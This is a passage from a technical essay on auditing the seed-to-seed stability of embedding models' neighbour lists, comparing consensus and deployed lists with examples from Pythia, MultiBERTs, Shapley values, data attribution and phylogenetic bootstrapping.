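Larger models recovered faster in the fourth phase. The smallest hardly recovered and finished about as far apart as they had started. The five seeds included one of the two 410-million-parameter runs that van der Wal and colleagues had identified as unstable, which would tend to make the largest models look less alike. The advantage of size may therefore be somewhat greater than measured.

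Agreement also depended on the token. By the end of training, models with different seeds made fairly similar predictions for common tokens and function words such as "the". They agreed less on infrequent tokens than they had at the start of training, and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on function words. An average over all text can therefore hide disagreement about the rare, specific terms that often matter most in a medical or legal file.

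Fehlauer and colleagues saw broadly the same phases on a test of grammar. In the MultiBERTs they saw only the last two, because the published checkpoints start too late to show the first two. Their text sample was small and mostly English. They caution that the gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training may have affected the early phases.

Auditors who use small models as stand-ins may underestimate how stable a large model is, though the size of the error is uncertain. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement falls only slowly as models grow, in proportion to N^(−γ), where N here is the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. For the Pythia models, γ was 0.138. If that trend continued to 12 billion parameters, disagreement would be about 37% lower than at 410 million. The researchers also found more disagreement on specialised material, such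 as chess games and chemical formulas, than on general text.

Retraining only small models can also leave instability undetected. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs with unusual accuracy and found two, both among the 410-million-parameter models and both with sudden jumps in training error. A developer who had trained only the four smaller sizes would have seen no such failures.

Van der Wal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the stability of representations in small models is a strong indicator of their stability in larger ones. Their evidence is that measures of linguistic information and of change between checkpoints followed similar paths during training at every size, with average correlations from 0.94 to 0.99. This similar development is compatible with Fehlauer and colleagues' result, but it doesn't show that two large models differ from each other as much as two small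 ones do.

Using less training data is no safer than using a smaller model. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), a study of Bayesian neural networks, warns that adding data can sharply increase the variation between runs at some training-set sizes. Runs on a tenth of the appeals might therefore overstate or understate the variation between runs on all of them.

All these comparisons concern the models' outputs, not their neighbour lists. As the recommender example showed, two models can make identical predictions from embeddings with different cosines. Near ties around rank k can also change the lists even when predictions hardly change. Better agreement between large models' predictions is therefore only weak evidence that their neighbour lists are more stable.

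PolyPythias lets an auditor test this directly without training any models. The auditor could embed the same 1,000 appeals with all 50 models and compare the average overlap of neighbour lists at each size. If overlap rises steadily with size, the auditor has some basis for a cautious guess about larger models of the same kind. That guess would apply only to average stability, because T's frequency among small models could still be quite different from its frequency among large ones.

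### Testing a substitute with one more training

A developer who can afford one retraining can use it to check a cheap substitute. If the developer still has the original data and settings, the retrained and deployed models are two independent runs of the full recipe. Two runs are enough to measure average overlap but not T's frequency. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the extra run would cost about $100,000 to $130,000.

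Suppose the two full runs have an average overlap of 0.60, while adapter replicates have 0.90. The adapters then miss much of the variation between full runs, so a neighbour's appearance in all 20 adapter replicates is only weak evidence that it would recur under the full recipe. If both averages are 0.60, the match supports using adapters as a substitute, but they could still be wrong about individual cases.

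### Who can run the method

The developer usually has the training data, code, settings and computers needed to retrain the model. An outside auditor with the same materials and enough money can retrain it independently. An auditor who has only the model's weights can train adapters on suitable data but can't repeat the original training or resample its corpus.

Many outside auditors have access only to an interface. If it returns embeddings, they can build a neighbour list for the deployed model but not for any replicate. If it returns only decisions or text, they can't build any neighbour list. A published family of retrained models might show them how unstable similar models are, but it can't supply the neighbour frequencies for the model they are auditing.

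These auditors need the developer's cooperation. The developer could train the replicates and hand over each one's embeddings of the pool and the queries, so the auditor could run the searches without seeing the weights. For the encoder in the budget, a million embeddings of 768 numbers take about 3 gigabytes per replicate at four bytes per number. The auditor should choose the seeds and the number of replicates beforehand and ask for every run, including failed ones, so that the developer can't select a flattering set.

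To verify the developer's work, an independent laboratory could train a few replicates and check whether their neighbour lists overlap with the developer's about as much as the developer's overlap with one another. Rerunning one seed elsewhere may not be enough, because a different graphics processor can change the list as much as a new seed does.

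## Does the consensus describe the deployed model or an average of many?

Even a carefully verified set of replicates consists of models that the agency doesn't use. In the appeals example, the deployed model lists P, R and S. Its list overlaps with the replicates' lists by 0.53 on average, while their lists overlap with one another by 0.77. The consensus list is P, T and R, so an auditor who reports it names T instead of S.

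### The deployed list is one draw from the recipe

The developer trained the deployed model with one seed, s₀. Whether T is on the resulting list is a yes-or-no fact about that one set of weights. T's seed frequency covers all the seeds the developer could have used, so it is a property of the training recipe.

If the developer picked the seed s₀ at random, a case with true frequency f across retrained models is on the deployed model's list with probability f, so the frequency can also be used to predict that list. This is useful to an outside auditor who can't obtain the deployed model's embeddings, but unnecessary once the auditor has seen the list. Even if the auditor knows that f is exactly 0.6, predicting that the deployed model lists the case will be wrong 40% of the time.

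The gap between 0.53 and 0.77 is weak evidence that the deployed model is unusual. Each model's average overlap with the other five is 0.53 for the deployed model, 0.60 for replicates 3 and 5, and 0.80 for replicates 1, 2 and 4. The deployed model comes last, but if it is an ordinary run of the recipe, it had about a one in six chance of doing so. Averaging over all 1,000 appeals would measure each overlap better but wouldn't change that chance. It takes 19 replicates to reduce it to one in 20.

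### The case for reading only the deployed list

The argument against consensus has four steps:

1. The audit concerns decisions about real appeals.
2. Only the deployed model contributes to those decisions.
3. What that model treats as alike depends on its weights, and the deployed list comes directly from those weights.
4. The replicates' lists are therefore evidence about models that decide nothing, so the auditor should report the deployed list.

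For an audit of the agency's current decisions, the first three steps are hard to dispute. The deployed list has no sampling error, and S may be the file the auditor most needs to read, for instance if it shares only a letterhead with the new appeal.

The fourth step goes too far, because the replicates can help to explain why S is on the list. If none of 50 replicates lists S, its place is probably due to chance in training, and retraining would probably remove it. If nearly all of them list S, a new seed won't help, and the developer has to look for the cause in the data or the recipe. Someone whose appeal the agency refused might also object that the outcome depended on a random number, and replicates are the obvious way to test that.

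Other audits don't satisfy the first two steps. A regulator might have to approve a recipe that 12 regional offices will each use to train their own model. Those models don't exist yet, so the best evidence available is how often neighbours recur across retrained models. Scholars such as Antoniak and Mimno use the model only as an instrument for studying the people who wrote a corpus.

Both the deployed list and the consensus are useful to an agency that retrains its model every three months. The deployed list describes this quarter's decisions, while the consensus helps predict later lists. If each new model starts from a fresh seed, a case with a frequency of 0.6 should appear on about 2.4 of the next four lists. If the developer starts each version from the current weights, the lists will probably change less than they do across independent replicates, since Ravanbakhsh and colleagues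 found that models disagree less when they share more of their training.

### Artifacts and procedures

Most published findings about BERT come from a few released sets of weights, so it is hard to know whether a finding reflects BERT's design or the quirks of one training run. Sellam and colleagues published the MultiBERTs partly to address this problem. They distinguish a trained artifact, which is one particular set of weights, from the procedure that produced it, which is roughly the training recipe.

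The Multi-Bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in a score averaged over seeds by resampling both the seeds and the test examples. One of its designs compares the average with a single fixed baseline and does not account for any uncertainty about the baseline itself.

An auditor can use the deployed model as the baseline. Suppose that, over the 1,000 appeals, 58% of the deployed model's neighbours concern the same legal issue as the query, while the replicates average 66%, with a 95% interval for that average of 62% to 70%. The deployed model is then worse than the recipe's average on this measure. It may still be an ordinary run, because individual replicates could range from 55% to 77%.

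The range of the replicates is a better check on whether a model is ordinary. A model trained by the same procedure falls outside the range of 25 replicates on a given test about 8% of the time (2/26). The original BERT fell outside the MultiBERTs' range on the two tests mentioned earlier, but not on most others. If a deployed model falls outside the range on several unrelated tests, the auditor should doubt that the developer has reproduced the training procedure.

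### Explanations true to the model or to the data

Researchers who explain a model's output by its input features have had a similar dispute. Many of them use Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. The method reveals the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)]

Here φᵢ is the credit given to feature i, M is the number of features, and the sum runs over all M! orders. B is the set of features revealed before i, and v(B) is the expected output when only the features in B are known.

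The dispute is about how to treat the unknown features. The observational version gives them values that usually accompany the known ones, while the interventional version ignores any connection between known and unknown features. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and never uses x₂. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.8, and both equal 1 for the person in question. The interventional version gives x₁ a credit of 1 and x₂ a credit of 0. In the observational version, knowing only x₂ raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, so x₂ gets ½(0.8 + 0) = 0.4 and x₁ gets ½(1 + 0.2) = 0.6.

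Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right version of the Shapley value depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on data from a lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell far more with the interventional ranking. They call such explanations "true to the model" and recommend them for people who want to know why one lender's model refused them. The experiment measures success by the model's own prediction, which suits that purpose, but some of the changes it tests, such as setting age to the average, are impossible for a real applicant.

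To test explanations that are "true to the data", Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. With a Lasso model, observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did. The Lasso tends to pick a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest, even if the dropped ones matter. They got similar results using interventional values with the Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes.

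A deployed model's neighbour list is true to the model in this sense. A consensus list is harder to classify. A single training run selects somewhat arbitrarily among near-tied neighbours, and combining runs spreads the credit among them, much as the Elastic Net does. But a consensus can also reflect the training method more than the data, as when fastText consistently reversed an association that two other methods found. Chen and colleagues consider truth to the model the best choice for most uses of explanation, which clearly include an audit of current decisions. However, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy.

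### Tracing one model's similarities to its training data

A further parallel comes from data attribution, which predicts how a model's behaviour would change if its training data changed. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, point out that earlier methods predict the average over newly trained models and can't predict what would have happened to one specific model. They split the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

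E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²]

The vector w gives a weight to each training example, f(w) is the measured output of the resulting model, f̂(w) is the prediction, and E averages over seeds. A better prediction method can shrink the first part, which comes from error in predicting the average output, but not the second, which is the variance between seeds. If the cosine between S and the new appeal has a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds, even a perfect prediction of the average will typically differ from an individual model's value by about 0.05.

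Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second part by fixing the initial parameters, the data order and every other random choice. To delete an example, they give it a weight of zero, so the others keep their places in the training order. Their method works backwards through the whole training run to calculate how the output responds to a small change in each example's weight. When they deleted a random 1% of the training data of an image classifier, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for a language model with two billion parameters, fine-tuned with adapters. The predictions were less accurate when they deleted 20%.

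The measured output can be any number computed from the model, including the cosine between S and the new appeal. MAGIC could therefore estimate which training appeals made S and the new appeal similar in the deployed model, which neighbour frequencies don't show. In practice, each number analysed this way takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once.

MAGIC also requires a training program whose result responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard programs don't meet this requirement. A developer could retrain with a smoother program, but MAGIC would then explain the retrained model rather than the one in use.

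Ilyas and Engstrom note that perfect answers for single models can be averaged to answer questions about the learning algorithm, but the single-model answers can't be recovered from the average. Similarly, R's frequency of 3/5 can be calculated from the five replicates' neighbour lists, but the lists can't be reconstructed from the frequencies, so the developer should keep every list.

### Two kinds of run

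An average can even describe a model that the recipe never produces. Suppose half of all runs list P, R and S, and the other half list P, T and U, with these cosines:

| Case | First kind of run | Second kind of run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| R | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.700 |
| T | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.690 |
| S | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.630 |
| U | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

Ranking by average similarity gives P, R and T, which no run lists. A threshold of more than half keeps only P.

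Checking the consensus on held-out replicates wouldn't expose the problem. The list P, R, T shares two of its three cases with every run, an overlap of 0.67. The list P, R, S matches half of the runs exactly and shares only P with the others, so its average overlap is also 0.67. R and T never appear together, but as with the housing and disability appeals, only the individual lists show this.

If runs split evenly between two kinds, five replicates will include both kinds about 94% of the time. A kind that makes up only 10% of runs is easier to miss, and the developer needs 29 replicates to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

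Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, suggest studying the whole distribution of results over training runs, and look for training examples that greatly change this distribution without necessarily changing its mean. In the appeals example, removing a landmark decision from the corpus might give every run the cosines in the "Average" column. The averages and the averaged list would stay the same, but every model would now list P, R and T. An auditor who tracked only the averages would conclude that the decision had no effect.

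An audit of the deployed model need only report that its listed neighbours are P, R and S, and that about half of the models trained with the same recipe have P, T and U instead.

### A deployed model chosen as the best of several seeds

Developers often train several models and deploy the one that scores highest on validation cases, which are set aside for choosing between models. The deployed model is then not a random draw from the seeds, so ordinary replicates may misrepresent it. If models that list S also tend to score higher, S will appear less often among ordinary replicates than among the models a developer would choose.

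A strict replicate would repeat the selection too, by training five models and keeping the best, at five times the cost. A cheaper approach reweights replicates that already exist. With m replicates ranked by validation score, the one in place r is the best of a random group of b with probability

C(m − r, b − 1) / C(m, b)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. With 20 replicates and groups of five, the top replicate gets a weight of 0.25, the second 0.20 and the third 0.15, and the last four get none. Adding up the weights of the replicates that list S estimates its frequency under the developer's actual practice. The estimate is less precise, because the unequal weights leave about as much information as six or seven equally weighted replicates would.

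If the weighted and unweighted frequencies are close, the selection probably makes little difference to S. That is plausible when the validation scores differ mostly by luck. The winning run may not have more typical neighbours, because the most accurate settings Méroué and colleagues tested were not reliably the most stable.

In any case, the runs that the developer discarded are replicates that already exist, so an auditor should ask for them before requesting new ones.

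### When the deployed system is an ensemble

Some systems average the outputs of several models, and for these the objection to consensus largely disappears. If the agency sorted appeals by the average score of the five replicates, T's 5/5 would be a complete count of the models in use and would need no confidence interval. Another ensemble of five models trained the same way could still disagree with this one, as the voting groups of Méroué and colleagues did.

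An ensemble that averages its members' scores has no embedding of its own. Each member calculates its score from its own embedding, so a case that is very close to the query in every member will normally get nearly the same average score as the query. R is on only three of the five lists, so its average score might be different. Strict intersection was too sensitive to the number of replicates when used as an estimate, but it has a clear meaning here because the number of members is fixed. If the average weights members unequally, the auditor can report the total weight of the members that list each case.

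### How biologists report bootstrap trees

Since the 1980s, biologists have had to choose between a consensus and an annotated original when they report phylogenetic trees, which show how species descend from common ancestors. *Confidence Limits on Phylogenies* (Felsenstein, 1985) applied the bootstrap to these trees. The data form a table with a row for each species and a column for each character, such as an anatomical feature or a position in a DNA sequence. Felsenstein kept all the species, resampled the columns, and estimated a tree from each new table. He then counted how many trees contained each group of related species, and combined the groups found in more than half of the trees into a consensus tree.

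His example has ten fossil horses and nine characters. Ten trees tie for the best fit to the original data, each requiring 29 evolutionary changes, and four groups appear in all ten. But in 50 bootstrap samples, one of those groups appeared 47 times and the others only about two-thirds of the time. The consensus tree was not one of the ten best trees for the original data.

A majority rule can produce a neighbour list that matches none of the replicates. If the lists from three replicates are (A, B, X), (A, C, Y) and (B, C, Z), the majority list is (A, B, C).

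According to *MPBoot*, which introduces a faster bootstrap for trees, researchers can either build a consensus tree or map the bootstrap counts onto the tree estimated from the original data. For large collections of virus genomes, researchers usually estimate one tree, then score each group by the share of 100 or 1,000 replicate trees that contain it (*Assessing phylogenetic confidence at pandemic scales*). In *Applying the Bootstrap in Phylogeny Reconstruction*, Soltis and Soltis (2003) checked a year of articles in each of two journals and found that every study that reconstructed a phylogeny used the bootstrap to measure support for its groups.

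An auditor has a stronger reason than a biologist to annotate the original result instead of replacing it with a consensus. A biologist's tree estimates a history that nobody observed, so a consensus tree might be closer to the truth. The auditor is examining the deployed list itself, and a consensus can't be a more accurate version of that list.

Biologists have also misused such numbers. Felsenstein warned that the bootstrap describes the tree that repeated sampling of characters would produce, which may not be the true tree. As Soltis and Soltis recount, a 1993 simulation study by Hillis and Bull found that groups with at least 70% support were usually real under certain conditions, including equal rates of change. Many biologists then adopted 70% as a general cutoff, whether or not those conditions held. Auditors who publish frequencies should expect readers to invent similar cutoffs.

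Each percentage also applies to a single group. Two groups with 95% support each might appear together in only 90% of trees. By the same reasoning, three neighbours with frequencies of 0.95 each might appear together on only 85% of lists.

### Replace, annotate or deploy another run

| Remedy | Result for the new appeal | Suitable for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the deployed list with a consensus | P, T, R | Audits of a recipe or a corpus | Leaves out S |
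| Annotate the deployed list with frequencies | P (5/5), R (3/5), S (0/5) | Audits of the model in use | Leaves out T unless the auditor adds it |
| Deploy the most reproducible run | P, R, T | Choosing a model before it goes into use | Changes decisions if a model is already in use |

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, chose a representative run. They collected 20 million choices from an image network, each picking the odd one out of three pictured objects, and summarised the choices with a small number of interpretable dimensions. Because the summary depends on a random start, they ran it with 32 seeds. They split the objects in half, used one half to match each dimension to its closest counterpart in the other runs, and measured the agreement on the other half. They used the run with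 the highest average agreement for all later analyses.

A developer can choose the run with the highest average overlap on half of the queries, then check that overlap on the rest. Splitting the queries this way keeps lucky matches from inflating the result.

But Mahner and colleagues were choosing between summaries of a single fixed network, whereas deploying a different replicate changes the model that helps decide appeals. Replicates 1, 2 and 4 each have an average overlap of 0.83 with the other replicates, and all three list P, R and T, so switching to one of them would make the deployed list match the majority consensus. The switch could also change the recommendation for many appeals that nobody had complained about. The agency would need to compare the old and new recommendations and test the new model's accuracy before switching.

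A representative run also has the faults that all runs of the recipe share. If every replicate groups appeals by law firm, the most typical one will too. If there are two kinds of run, the chosen model belongs to one of them, and calling it "representative" hides the other. Choosing a representative run works best when the developer has several equally accurate candidates and hasn't yet deployed any of them.

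### An annotated list for the new appeal

For a model already in use, annotation is the best default. The table adds invented cosines and ranks to the running example, in which the replicates differ only in their seeds:

| Case | Rank in deployed model | Cosine in deployed model | Replicates that list it | 95% interval | Median rank in replicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.86 | 5/5 | 0.48 to 1 | 1 |
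| R | 2 | 0.79 | 3/5 | 0.15 to 0.95 | 3 |
| S | 3 | 0.77 | 0/5 | 0 to 0.52 | 40 |
| T (not on deployed list) | 4 | 0.76 | 5/5 | 0.48 to 1 | 2 |

T is in the table because it appears in at least half of the replicates' lists. A table limited to the deployed model's list would omit T and so hide the most obvious difference between the deployed model and the replicates.

The ranks show that the two discrepancies have different causes. T misses the deployed list by only 0.01, so the deployed model places it nearly as close to the new appeal as S, and the auditor should read both files. If T had ranked 200th, the deployed model would differ substantially from the replicates on it. S falls well short of the list in the replicates, with a median rank of 40, so the deployed model places it much closer to the new appeal than the replicates usually do.

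The auditor should also report how often the full list recurs. None of the five replicates lists exactly P, R and S, but three list P, R and T.

### Testing the deployed model without retraining

Changing the inputs can show what S and the new appeal have in common in the deployed model, which replicates can't do, and it needs no training. For example, Chen and colleagues altered loan applicants' features and recorded the predicted risk. Mahner and colleagues changed the colour, shape and background of images to see which dimensions responded.

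For the appeals, a caseworker could reword the new appeal in 20 ways without changing its facts, and the auditor could search for the neighbours of each version. If S stays on the list in 18 of the 20 searches, its position in the deployed model is robust to wording, even though none of the five replicates listed it. If S stays in only four, another applicant with the same facts might get a different list. The count depends on who does the rewording, so the auditor should publish the reworded texts alongside the count.

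The auditor can then change one fact in S at a time, such as the type of benefit or the office that handled the case, and see which change lowers the cosine most. The edited appeals have to remain believable. Chen and colleagues report that interventional explanations are often criticised for testing models on combinations of features that could never occur. The same criticism would apply to a housing appeal with a paragraph about a parking fine pasted into it.

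The similarity between two appeals may not affect the model's decisions. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time from their summary and measured how the predicted choices changed. They found that people and the network often made the same choice based on different dimensions. Two appeals can likewise receive the same recommendation for unrelated reasons. To check, the auditor could make the same edit to S and the new appeal, such as removing a missed deadline from both, and record the deployed model's score before and after. If the score rises by 0.20 for one appeal and doesn't change for the other, the deployed model treats them differently in the respect that matters to the applicant, even though S is third on the list.
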